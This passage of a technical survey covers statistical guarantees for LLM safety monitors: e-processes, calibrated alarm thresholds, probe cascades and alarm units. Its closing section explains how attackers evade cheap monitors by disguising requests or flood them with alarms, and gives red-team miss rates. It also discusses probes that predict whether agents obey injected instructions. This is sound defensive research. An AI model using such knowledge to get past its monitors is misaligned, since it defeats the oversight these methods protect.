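The sum runs over every possible next score s, and the last step holds because probabilities add up to 1. M therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays a fair game. No rule for when to stop can raise the gambler's average wealth above one dollar. A process that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 under any stopping rule is called an e-process.

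Now suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 dollars, and let q be the probability of getting there. The average final wealth is at least 20q, because wealth is never negative, and at most 1, because the game is fair. So q is at most 1/20, or 5%. For any α, this is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939:

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The limit covers the entire run, and the operator does not need to know the run's length in advance. M is also the best e-process for this purpose, since no other has a higher average logarithm on failed runs.

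### When the ratio is only an estimate

Nobody knows the two probability distributions exactly, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio. For each step, they train a logistic regression to predict success from the scores so far. If f is the predicted probability of success and π is the share of all runs that succeed, the estimate is:

M̂ₜ = (1 − f)/f × π/(1 − π)

If 80% of runs succeed and the regression predicts a 40% chance of success after the third step, M̂ is 1.5 × 4 = 6. The prediction would have to fall to one in six for M̂ to reach 20.

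The proof no longer applies when the ratio is estimated, because an estimated ratio may average more than 1 on successful runs. One alternative in the experiments kept the threshold of 1/α but lowered it by a random factor at the final step. This method is valid when the ratio is exact, but it exceeded its false-alarm limit on four of the six test collections. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the excess was small (41% against a limit of 40%). Sadhuka and colleagues think errors in the estimated ratios are the likely cause.

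They repair the guarantee by calibrating the threshold as well. They hold back half of the calibration runs and find the highest value of M̂ in each successful one. They then use a binomial calculation to choose a threshold from these maxima that has at most a chance δ of flagging more than a share α of future successful runs. With α and δ both at 5%, this requires at least 59 successful held-back runs. With fewer, the method sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm.

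With a calibrated threshold, a poorly estimated ratio reduces recall but doesn't cause extra false alarms. Calibration uses only the maximum from each run, so repeated checks within a run don't matter. But unlike an anytime-valid test, this version doesn't cover runs of any length. Future runs must be about as long as those used for calibration, because a longer run has more chances to reach a high value.

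Sadhuka and colleagues tested the calibrated version on mathematics and question answering. On HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%, it caught 78% of failed runs and flagged 31% of successful ones. On MATH competition problems, stopping flagged runs cut token use by 16% and lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. Rules that acted on the verifier's own scores needed over 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

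### One threshold on the raw score

The calibrated guarantee holds for any score, so the monitor doesn't have to use the estimated ratio. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor without it, which raises an alarm at the first step where a safety score falls below a fixed threshold λ. A safe run triggers a false alarm exactly when its lowest score is below λ, so the paper calibrates λ on the lowest scores of whole runs.

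They give two rules for choosing it. The first, conformal risk control, limits the false positive rate on average. Let n be the number of safe calibration runs, k the number that λ would flag, and ε the limit. The operator picks the highest λ for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Adding 1 to k counts the next run as if λ would flag it. With 199 safe runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them.

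The second rule limits the false positive rate with high probability. The operator computes an upper confidence bound on the true rate for each λ and picks the highest λ whose bound is no more than ε. The bound falls below the true rate for at most a fraction δ of possible calibration sets. With the same 199 runs and δ = 5%, the bound used by Schirmer and colleagues allows the threshold to flag only three of the runs.

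If many operators each collected their own 199 safe runs, their true false positive rates under the average rule would average 5%, but about 46% of the operators would exceed 5%, assuming no two runs have the same lowest score. Under the high-probability rule, the rates would average about 2%, and only about 1% of operators would exceed 5%. Each operator calibrates only once, so the high-probability rule is safer if exceeding the limit would have serious consequences, though its stricter threshold catches fewer harmful runs.

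Either rule can limit missed detections instead of false alarms. The operator calibrates on unsafe runs and picks the lowest λ that keeps the share of misses within the limit. E-valuator doesn't guarantee a limit on misses. But a single threshold can't be tuned to both limits independently, and Schirmer and colleagues found that a low limit on misses led to a high false positive rate.

### Comparing the two methods

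Schirmer and colleagues compared their two threshold rules with both versions of E-valuator, giving all four the same scores and calibration data. For mathematics, they used MATH solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and Mistral-7B, which got 26% right. A separate 7-billion-parameter model scored each step. For harmful content, they used conversations in which Anthropic's red-teamers tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the safety classifier Llama Guard scored these after every turn. They also used FineHarm, a collection of single replies, where a small model trained on the same collection scored every token.

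All four monitors stayed within their false-alarm limits, except that E-valuator with the uncalibrated threshold of 1/α exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. An inaccurate ratio can cause this.

| Test | Highest recall | Earliest alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, strict limits | Uncalibrated E-valuator, which broke its limit on Mistral | Both single thresholds |
| Red-team conversations | Calibrated E-valuator | Both single thresholds |
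| FineHarm | Both single thresholds | Both single thresholds |

On mathematics, the calibrated E-valuator and the high-probability threshold had similar recall, and the average rule had higher recall than the high-probability threshold. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. Recall was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the scoring model had trained on similar data, but stayed below 80% on the red-team conversations.

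The single thresholds flagged wrong solutions after about half of the steps, much sooner than E-valuator did. As in Itkin's results, the delay is measured only on failures that a monitor catches, so a monitor with higher recall can look slower. This can't fully explain the gap, because on FineHarm the thresholds caught more and reacted sooner. One very low score is enough to cross a fixed threshold, whereas E-valuator's ratio rises sharply only if such scores, at that point in a run, separated failed runs from successful ones in the calibration data.

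Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite when they compared E-valuator with a threshold calibrated on raw scores. On HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%, the threshold caught 36% of failed runs and E-valuator caught 78%. On MATH, with a limit of 30%, E-valuator stopped failed runs after 5.5 steps on average, while every alternative took at least 6.8.

The verifiers probably account for much of the disagreement. On HotpotQA, the raw threshold flagged only 12% of successful runs, although its limit was 40%. The verifier was a language model that wrote its probability as text, and such models tend to repeat a few round numbers. If many runs share the same lowest score, a threshold must flag all of them or none, so it can end up far below its limit. E-valuator can separate these runs by combining scores from several steps. Schirmer and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since E-valuator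 had higher recall than the simple threshold when the scores were weak and lower recall when they were strong.

### Free scores instead of a verifier

To avoid running a separate verifier, Schirmer and colleagues also tested a score that the generating model produces anyway. For each step of Mistral's solutions, they took the lowest log-probability the model had given to any token, assuming that a very uncertain token signals an error.

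At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the monitors caught roughly half of the wrong solutions with this score and more than 90% with the separate verifier. Random alarms at that rate would catch about 30%, so this score is only moderately better than chance. The false-alarm guarantee holds for both scores because it doesn't depend on how well a score detects errors.

Both methods could also use an activation probe's scores without modification. But the log-probability result is weak evidence of how well a probe would do, because a probe learns from labelled examples.

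### Lower thresholds for e-processes

Ville's inequality gives a worst-case bound on the false-alarm probability. The probability equals 5% only if a successful run always ends with M at exactly 20 or at zero. In practice, M often jumps past 20 or finishes between zero and 20, which makes the true probability lower than 5%. A monitor with a threshold of 20 therefore waits for more evidence than a 5% false-alarm rate requires.

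Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, lower the threshold without changing the e-process. They run the e-process on independent harmless data up to a fixed length and record the highest value in each run. With 4,999 runs and α = 5%, they set the threshold at the 4,750th-lowest of these values, which leaves 249 above it. Conformal risk control uses the same calculation, (249 + 1)/(4,999 + 1) = 5%, and the 5% limit likewise holds on average.

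The method was tested on 700-token texts using watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a language model's text that let a detector recognise it later. For three e-processes, the threshold fell from 20 to between 9.4 and 9.9, so the detectors needed about 0.7 nats less evidence. False positive rates on text without a watermark rose from 1.0–3.2% to 3.0–6.0%. With 500 texts in each test, the higher rates are consistent with the 5% limit.

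For the weaker of two watermarks, the lower thresholds raised the share detected by 1 to 3 percentage points. They also cut the average delay by 16 to 18%, or about 24 tokens for the slowest detector and 11 for the other two. The stronger watermark was so easy to detect that the lower thresholds cut the delay by only about one token.

The gain depends on how conservative the original e-process is. In a simulated stream of 250 measurements, one process stayed at 1 on most normal data. Its calibrated threshold was 1.42, and using that threshold instead of 20 raised the detection rate from 51% to 78%. For 2,000 measurements, the calibrated threshold for the same process was 2.84. An operator who calibrated on short runs and then monitored longer ones would get too many false alarms.

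Watermark detection is an unusually favourable case, because the detector's inputs follow a known distribution on unmarked text and an operator can generate as many reference runs as needed. The operator of an activation monitor would have to collect real harmless traffic instead.

Ding and colleagues also handle changes that begin late in a run, when an e-process may have lost most of its value on normal data. They divide the starting value equally among copies of the process, each of which starts accumulating evidence at a different step. The average of e-processes is still an e-process, so Ville's inequality applies to the total. With T possible starting points, the copy that starts at the onset has only 1/T of the starting value, so the alarm needs at most ln T extra nats of evidence. For 2,000 starting points this is 7.6 nats, more than twice the 3 nats needed to reach 20.

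The division can still improve detection. In simulations with 2,000 measurements and a change after the first 70% of them, the divided process detected all of the changes and the original detected 7% of them.

### A guarantee about the signal, not the answer

An e-process needs no calibration data if its designer can state a hypothesis that the data themselves make testable. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, use this to decide when a reasoning model should stop thinking and answer. After each passage of reasoning, they make the model give a provisional answer. Their main signal is stability, which rises as the model repeats the same answer. The evidence for stopping is:

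Eₜ = (1 + λ₁φ₁) × (1 + λ₂φ₂) × … × (1 + λₜφₜ)

Here φ is the amount by which the signal exceeds its own slow-moving average, limited to between −1 and 1. The stake λ lies between 0 and ½ and depends only on earlier passages. If φ is 0.4 and λ is 0.5, E grows by 20%. As long as φ averages zero or less given the past, E is an e-process, and its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. A second e-process accumulates evidence that the answers are becoming less stable, in which case the system stops working on the problem.

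Ville's inequality thus limits how often the system stops when the signal has no upward drift, but not how often it stops on a wrong answer, because a model can repeat a mistake several times before correcting it. With α at 10%, 26% of all runs stopped early on a wrong answer that the model would have corrected had it continued. With α at 1%, 13% did. These runs made up 36% and 19%, respectively, of those that would have ended correctly.

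Even the guarantee about the signal is doubtful in practice, because the slow average lags behind a gradual rise, which breaks the assumption. Lee and colleagues prove a weaker limit for this case, equal to α times the average final value of E. That value ranged from 158 to 1,118 across 12 combinations of model and test set, so even at α = 1% the limit is above 100% and rules nothing out.

With half the usual tokens, the stopping rule still reached 57% accuracy, compared with 44% for the best of the calibrated rules and 73% for full reasoning. Lowering α consistently reduced errors, so an operator could use α to adjust such a rule, but would need labelled runs to measure the actual error rate.

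### What the guarantees assume

| Method | What the false-alarm limit covers | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator, threshold 1/α | Successful runs of any length | The estimated ratio is exact |
| E-valuator, calibrated | Successful runs, for all but a share δ of calibration sets | New successful runs resemble the calibration runs, including in length |
| Single threshold, average rule | Safe runs, on average over calibration sets | New safe runs resemble the calibration runs |
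| Single threshold, high-probability rule | Safe runs, for all but a share δ of calibration sets | New safe runs resemble the calibration runs |
| Ding and colleagues' thresholds | Harmless runs up to a fixed length, on average over reference sets | New harmless runs resemble the reference runs |
| Lee and colleagues' stopping rule | Signals with no upward drift | The signal really has no upward drift |

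The most fragile assumption is that live traffic resembles the calibration data. It fails when users bring new kinds of tasks, when agents work for longer, or when an update to the guarded model shifts a probe's scores. When Lee and colleagues applied thresholds calibrated on one model and one set of mathematics problems to other models and problem sets, the trade-off between tokens and accuracy became much worse. They could not always recalibrate for each new setting, because 50 labelled runs were often too few to satisfy a strict limit.

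E-valuator's original threshold also has this problem, because its ratio is estimated from past runs. The calibrated methods also assume that the labels are correct and that the operator chose the score before calibrating. If the operator tries ten scores on the same calibration runs and keeps the one with the best results, the stated guarantee no longer holds.

An attacker who disguises harmful requests can invalidate a limit on missed detections, because the disguised runs no longer resemble the harmful runs used for calibration. A false-alarm limit is unaffected because it concerns only harmless runs. Each of these limits applies to a single run, so a user who starts many runs has a higher chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

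When harm is rare, the limit on the false positive rate must be far stricter than the 5 to 50% used in most of these experiments. At a limit of 0.001%, the average rule needs at least 99,999 safe calibration runs, and the threshold must not flag any of them. The high-probability rule needs about 300,000 with δ at 5%. Ville's inequality only requires raising the threshold on the ratio from 20 to 100,000, or from 3.0 to 11.5 nats. But the ratio must then be accurate for score sequences so rare that a few hundred calibration runs probably won't include one.

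## Guarantees when an agent is checked many times

The monitors that Schirmer and colleagues compared each keep one alarm threshold for a whole run. A designer may want a different threshold at each step, because a probe can be unreliable at the start of a task and accurate a few steps later. Knowing each threshold's error rate is then not enough to work out how many good runs the whole series will stop. Two studies from 2026 examine this problem in agents with activation probes, one using the probes to save computation and the other using them to detect attacks.

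### Aborting runs that seem bound to fail

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, tried to stop agent runs early when they were going to fail. The agents worked in TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In each round, the model takes an action and receives a response. After each of the first six actions, a linear probe reads the activation at the action's last token and estimates whether the run will fail. At each of these checks, or gates, the system aborts the run if the probe's score exceeds that round's threshold.

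An early gate can save more tokens than a late one because more of the run remains. A late gate has more evidence, but over a third of the runs ended within two rounds, so it has fewer runs left to stop.

The worst error here is aborting a run that would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues measure it with recall, which they define as the share of successful runs that pass every gate. For most monitors, recall means the share of bad cases caught, which here would be the share of failing runs aborted. If 90% of successful runs pass every gate, the false positive rate is 10% per run.

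### How errors combine over several gates

Suppose each of two gates would pass 98 of 100 successful runs. Then 98 runs finish if both gates would abort the same two runs, but only 96 finish if they would abort different ones. A designer cannot tell which will happen from the pass rates alone. With six such gates, anywhere from 88% to 98% of successful runs could finish.

Both ends of the range are realistic. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes a two-step agent that analyses network attacks. Its steps had error rates of 4.9% and 5.2%, and 10.0% of runs had an error in at least one step, close to the worst case of 10.1%, the sum of the two rates. In Ruan and colleagues' cascade, the gates' errors overlapped much more.

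A cautious designer could assume that the errors never overlap and divide the permitted losses equally among the gates. To keep 90% of successful runs over six gates, each gate would then have to keep 98.3%. This is safe, but much of the permitted loss goes unused if the errors do overlap. It also requires a lot of data, because a pass rate close to 100% is hard to establish from a small sample.

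### Exact binomial thresholds

A gate that passes 98 of 100 successful calibration runs may pass fewer than 98% of future ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. For each possible threshold, they count the successful runs that pass and compute the true pass rate at which a count at least that high would occur only 5% of the time. They choose the lowest threshold whose computed rate meets the gate's target.

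The calculation is simplest when every calibration run passes. If the true pass rate is 95%, the probability that n independent runs all pass is 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59. A designer therefore needs at least 59 successful runs to conclude, with 95% confidence, that a gate stops no more than 5% of them. In general:

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, so n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Here α is the largest share of good runs that the gate may stop, and δ is the accepted chance that the calibration sample is misleading. The same formula applies to harmless cases and false alarms. If the threshold flags even one of the calibration runs, the designer needs considerably more of them:

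| Limit on good runs stopped | Runs needed if none is stopped | Runs needed if one is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

All of these figures are for 95% confidence. They do not depend on how good the probe is, because they describe only how much we can learn about a rate from a sample.

Nuclear engineers have used this arithmetic since the early 1990s under the name Wilks' formula, and *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists the same sample sizes of 59 and 299. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, applied it to classifiers in general. They also simulated 1,000 data sets without it, setting the threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless examples in the sample. The true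 false positive rate exceeded 5% about half the time.

When data are scarce, the exact bound lets a gate abort few successful calibration runs. Ruan and colleagues give about 114 successful runs as typical of their splits. With that many, a gate with a 95% target may abort at most one, and a gate with a 90% target at most five. A gate with a 98% target needs at least 149 successful runs, so with 114 it can never abort anything.

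They compared this bound with a simpler conformal rule that meets its target only on average. In both cases, the target was to keep 95% of successful runs with a single gate at the first round. Gates with the exact bound kept 96.6% to 97.7%, depending on the model. The simpler rule saved more tokens but kept only 93.3% and 94.0% on two of the three models.

### Dividing the losses among the rounds

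Ruan and colleagues searched for the best target for each gate rather than deriving it. Each gate could have a target of 85%, 90%, 95%, 98% or 99%, or be switched off, which gives 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations over six rounds. For each combination, they set the thresholds on one fifth of the tasks and simulated the whole cascade on another fifth. The simulation counted each lost successful run only once, even if several gates would have stopped it. They then chose the combination that saved the most tokens while keeping enough successful runs, and used the other three fifths of the tasks for testing.

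Choosing the best of so many combinations favours those that did well on the validation runs by chance. To compensate, the search adds a margin of two percentage points, so a cascade meant to keep 90% of successful runs has to keep 92% in the simulation.

The margin helps the cascade keep enough successful runs, but does not guarantee that it will. Ruan and colleagues repeated the procedure over 20 random divisions of the TextCraft tasks with Qwen-2.5-7B. The cascade kept too few successful runs on the test data in up to 12 of the 20 divisions without a margin, depending on the target, and in at most four with one. The margin reduced token savings by about one percentage point at a 90% target and about ten points at 95%.

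### What the cascade saves

For comparison, Ruan and colleagues ran the same search with only one gate, choosing both its round and its target. The table shows the share of generated tokens that each method saved, averaged over 20 splits of the data.

| Task and model | Single gate, 90% kept | Cascade, 90% kept | Single gate, 95% kept | Cascade, 95% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 25.8% | 45.0% |
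| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 10.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 14.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 8.0% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 1.1% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 3.8% | 41.5% |

The cascade saved more in every case, and its relative advantage was greatest in WebShop, where some probes became accurate late. With Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's AUROC there rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third. A search over six gates can make almost no use of the first rounds and use several later ones instead.

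Giving every gate the same target worked badly, saving at most 8.3% of tokens with 90% of successful runs kept, and none in WebShop. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification* recommends equal shares as the default, but its agent had only two steps, with similar error rates. Equal shares make less sense when the probe is accurate at some rounds and close to chance at others.

The largest token saving, 60.2%, comes with the loss of a tenth of the successful runs, so tokens per completed task fall by about 56%. An operator who can easily repeat an aborted task might accept that loss. If each lost run disappoints a customer, the 45.0% saving at the stricter target may be the better choice. Ruan and colleagues measured only tokens and did not test whether the system also became faster or cheaper to run.

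The cascade saves less when the probe is weaker. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, it saved 10.7% with Qwen-2.5-7B and kept 94.3% of successful runs, slightly below the 95% target. It saved only 2.4% with Qwen3-1.7B, which succeeded less often and so provided fewer runs for calibration.

### Are activations necessary?

Ruan and colleagues also replaced the probe with a classifier that had no access to activations and instead used the model's token probabilities, the length of the text and the number of earlier error messages. At a 95% target in WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, this classifier saved 9.9% of tokens, compared with 41.6% for the probe. Adding these features to the probe brought no further gain.

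Those features are crude, though, and a monitor that analyses the text more thoroughly may do better. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network on records of each agent's actions, tool calls and results. They set its thresholds to flag 10% of successful runs, a limit that holds only on average. Across four benchmarks, the network flagged between 56.1% and 93.0% of failing runs before they ended. Nobody has compared it with Ruan and colleagues' probes on the same tasks, so we don't yet know how much the activations add over a good text monitor.

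*Learn then Bet* (2026) reports that its monitor cut a coding agent's token use by 34.5% on a harder task, repairing real software. The monitor also stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. The share of finished runs that were correct rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. These percentages would fit a test with 22 successful runs, three of which the monitor stopped, or a small multiple of those numbers. If so, the 13.6% false positive rate is only a rough estimate.

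### Certifying a frozen cascade

The search uses the validation runs to choose the cascade, so the same runs cannot also be used to prove that it works. For a formal guarantee, Ruan and colleagues propose freezing the probes and thresholds and testing the cascade once on fresh runs. The designer counts how many successful runs pass all six gates and applies the exact binomial bound to that count. If the bound falls below the target, the system does not abort any runs.

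This avoids both earlier problems. The number of combinations searched no longer matters, because the cascade was fixed before anyone collected the new runs. Overlap between gates does not matter either, because the count covers the whole cascade.

Under the formula above, a designer needs at least 149 successful runs to certify that a cascade keeps 98% of such runs, and at least 299 to certify 99%. With 114 successes, the highest target the designer can certify is about 97.4%. Failed runs do not count, so an agent that succeeds half the time needs about 300 attempts to produce 149 successes.

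These are minimums, and they apply only if the cascade stops none of the successful runs in the sample. A cascade that truly keeps 99% of successful runs has only a 22% chance of keeping all 149, which is required to certify it at 98%. The savings in the table come from cascades that stop far more than 1% of successful runs. If a cascade truly keeps 92%, the designer needs about 600 successful runs for an even chance of certifying that it keeps at least 90%.

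The reported savings come from the search that uses a margin. Ruan and colleagues give no results for a cascade that passed the certification test, so the 60.2% saving has experimental support but no formal guarantee.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. TextCraft has 100 tasks, and the agent attempted each eight times. If a probe misjudges one successful attempt at a task, it may well misjudge the others, so 149 successes spread over 20 tasks are weaker evidence than 149 successes on different tasks. A designer has to decide what counts as one case before applying the formula.

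### Choosing the alarm unit

Xueping Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* treats the choice of alarm unit as central. The alarm unit is what an operator counts false alarms over, such as a single check, a run, a task or a user. The chance of at least one false alarm can grow with the number of checks in a unit. If each check has a 5% false positive rate, the rate over ten independent checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the checks are not independent, the rate could be anywhere from 5%, if the errors always coincide, to 50%, if they never do. An operator whose reviewers open a case once per task has to plan for the rate per task. Testing the monitor on more single checks would give a more precise estimate of the 5% but would not show where in that range the rate per task lies.

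The remedy is to calibrate on whole units. Gao sets the threshold from the highest score in each harmless unit, much as Schirmer and colleagues used the most suspicious score in each run. The calculation is equivalent to Ruan and colleagues' bound. With 100 harmless units, a 5% limit allows one of them to exceed the threshold, and a 10% limit allows four. The units must be independent of one another, but steps within a unit may depend on one another in any way. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) also proves that steps may be dependent in this way for conformal risk control over whole agent runs.

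### A good ranking that catches nothing

Gao tested this approach with Qwen2.5-7B on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads tool results that contain hidden instructions from an attacker. Just after the agent received such a result, and before its next action, a probe used the agent's activations to predict whether it would carry out the attacker's instruction.

Each alarm unit was one attack scenario with up to ten attempts, as if the system might retry the task. Of the 82 scenarios in the test, 75 had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, so 31 had both and counted towards both the false positive rate and the detection rate. Gao fixed the probes and thresholds in advance and ran the test once.

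One probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 for ranking individual attempts. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, it caught none of the 38 harmful scenarios, and at 10% it caught four. It raised no false alarms at either setting.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss every harmful attempt when its threshold is set to flag few harmless ones. Suppose every harmful attempt scored higher than exactly 92% of harmless ones. The AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that flags only the top 5% of harmless attempts would be higher than every harmful score.

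Three other monitors failed differently: a probe that read only the last token of the request, a monitor that used the visible text, and a combination of the two. Their AUROCs were lower, about 0.79 to 0.80. At the 10% setting, they caught 53% to 58% of harmful scenarios but raised false alarms on 18.7% to 20.0% of harmless ones, about twice the intended rate. At the 5% setting, they caught only one or two of the 38 harmful scenarios.

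The excess false alarms are unlikely to be due to chance. For the last-token probe, the calibration data had put the false positive rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. If the test scenarios had resembled the calibration scenarios, the chance of 14 or more false alarms among 75 would have been about 0.2%. The two sets used different user tasks, and the monitors apparently gave higher scores to harmless attempts at the test tasks. The false alarms were also unevenly spread. At the 5% setting, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless scenarios overall but 14.3% of those involving Slack.

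The choice of alarm unit changed the results considerably. When Gao recalculated them with one attempt per scenario and a new threshold, the text monitor caught 36% of harmful scenarios at the 5% setting, compared with 5% when there were ten attempts. More attempts give each harmless scenario more chances of an unusually high score, so the threshold has to rise. An operator should therefore not rely on results measured with a different number of attempts than it allows per task.

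Gao had decided beforehand that the test needed at least 40 harmful scenarios. There were only 38, so Gao labelled the result as insufficiently supported. With zero detections in 38 scenarios, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 8%. The experiment also covered only one model, one layer and one kind of attack, and Gao does not conclude that activation monitors fail in general.

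### Certification, detection and transfer

Gao repeated the analysis in three other settings. The first reused McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations. In the second, the monitor predicted whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, before the model generated any text. In the third, an agent operated business software through a web browser, and the monitor predicted whether its task would fail. The figures below are for monitors that combine activations with text, except in the row for the averaging probe.

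| Setting | Harmless calibration units | Caught at 5% and 10% settings | False alarms at 5% and 10% settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 64% and 74% | 0.7% and 2.3% |
| Refusals | 372 | 72% and 78% | 2.4% and 9.1% |
| Hidden instructions | 100 | 3% and 58% | 0% and 20% |
| Hidden instructions, averaging probe | 100 | 0% and 11% | 0% and 0% |
| Browser tasks | 23 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

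An operator of such a monitor has to check separately whether the data are sufficient to certify a threshold, whether that threshold catches anything, and whether its false positive rate holds on new cases.

On the browser tasks, no threshold could be certified. The probe had an AUROC of 0.874, and the test contained 2,237 scored actions. But many of the actions came from variants of the same task, and the calibration set had only 23 independent harmless tasks. Even a 10% limit requires 29. Gao's monitor therefore never raised an alarm, and reporting this as a false positive rate of zero would be misleading.

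A small calibration set can also make a valid threshold too high. With 69 harmless conversations, the threshold for the 5% setting had to be the highest harmless score, and only 0.7% of harmless test conversations exceeded it. More calibration data would have allowed a lower threshold, which would probably have caught more harmful conversations.

More calibration data would not have helped the averaging probe on hidden instructions in the same way, because its threshold was already valid and the harmful scenarios did not score above it. Fixing this requires a better score, and AUROC is an unreliable way to choose one. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to focus on false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% setting made detection much worse, and Gao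 had already seen the test results, so the 10% result shows only that detection can improve while AUROC falls.

The high-stakes and refusal monitors did well on certification and transfer. Using activations also improved detection over text alone, which caught only 38% of high-stakes conversations and 61% of refusals at the 5% setting. Some requests in the refusal test were also in the training data, but the advantage remained when Gao excluded them. Gao had required an 80% detection rate at both settings, and neither monitor met this requirement. The requirement is a matter of judgement, and a monitor that catches 72% could still be useful as the first stage of a cascade.

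Updating the guarded model can shift a probe's false positive rate at a fixed threshold, and it can also make the probe's ranking worse. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, modified the models in up to 12 ways, then tested the same probes on the modified models. Storing the models' weights at lower precision reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Across all the updates, the median probe for harmful requests lost 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% false positive rate.

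Duan repaired the damaged probes in all 111 cases that needed it, without new labels, by realigning the new activations with the old ones. However, a realigned probe on an updated model needs a new certificate, based on a fresh set of harmless units, because the binomial bound applies only to the scores of the monitor that the designer froze.

### When a correct alarm makes things worse

A valid alarm is useful only if the response to it helps. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict when agents would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA questions, one agent's success rate then fell from 64% to between 34.7% and 38.5%, depending on the version of the intervention, while another's stayed about the same or fell slightly.

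The effect depends on three rates:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervening helps only if p exceeds d/(r + d), where p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r is the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. In a trial on ALFWorld, the interventions rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones, so they could help only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail. The actual share was about 89%, and the success rate rose by a few percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues suggest measuring these rates on about 50 tasks before switching such a system on.

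Ruan and colleagues' cascade is a special case of this formula. Aborting a run never rescues it, so r is zero and the success rate cannot rise. If the cascade keeps 90% of successful runs, an agent that succeeds half the time would complete 45% of its tasks instead of 50%, unless the operator uses some of the saved tokens for further attempts.

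## Attacks on the cheap stage: what red-teaming shows and what defences remain

Every error guarantee described so far assumes that new cases resemble the calibration data, but an attacker can keep rewording a request until it no longer resembles that data. Cascades are vulnerable to two kinds of attack. In evasion, the attacker keeps the first stage's score so low that the second stage never checks the request. In flooding, the attacker triggers the first stage so often that the second stage, or the people who review its alarms, cannot keep up.

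An attacker who evades the probe still needs a useful answer from the guarded model, and disguising the exchange can make that answer worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues applied two attacks that disguise requests and replies to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Since the loss varied so much, attackers may well find disguises that reduce the model's ability even less.

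Flooding exploits the way operators set their thresholds. Pramod and colleagues point out that an operator can fix only the share of harmless traffic that a monitor flags. This limits the total number of alarms only while misuse is rare, which it no longer is during a flood. Suppose a probe escalates 55,000 of a million daily exchanges and the second stage can check 60,000. If an attacker adds 20,000 requests that the probe escalates, 15,000 exchanges must wait or go unchecked, and most of the queue comes from honest users. Human reviewers would run out of time much sooner. The red-teaming described below measured whether attackers obtained harmful answers, so it provides no evidence about flooding.

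### Why recall on old attacks can mislead

Recall on a test set is an average over the attacks in it, but an attacker can reuse whichever attack works. Suppose a probe catches 990 of 1,000 known attack methods. An attacker who finds one of the other ten can use it for every later request, and the probe's recall on those requests will be close to zero.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar drop in an experiment. A probe on a Llama model caught every attack of two fixed kinds, but only 65% of attacks that the researchers picked from 21 candidates for their low probe scores. On a Mistral model, a probe trained for one kind of attack caught none of the adapted versions. The Llama probe also caught every attack of a third kind, but only because it flagged all texts with that kind of opening, including harmless ones.

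Kramár and colleagues tested their classifiers on two sets of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks. They made the first by applying publicly known jailbreaks to existing requests. For the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request to hide its purpose, and another model checked that the reply to the rewritten request was at least as harmful as the one an unrestricted version of Gemini gave to the original.

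| Classifier | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling-window probe, used in the cascade | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Attention probe | 2.40% | 43.39% |
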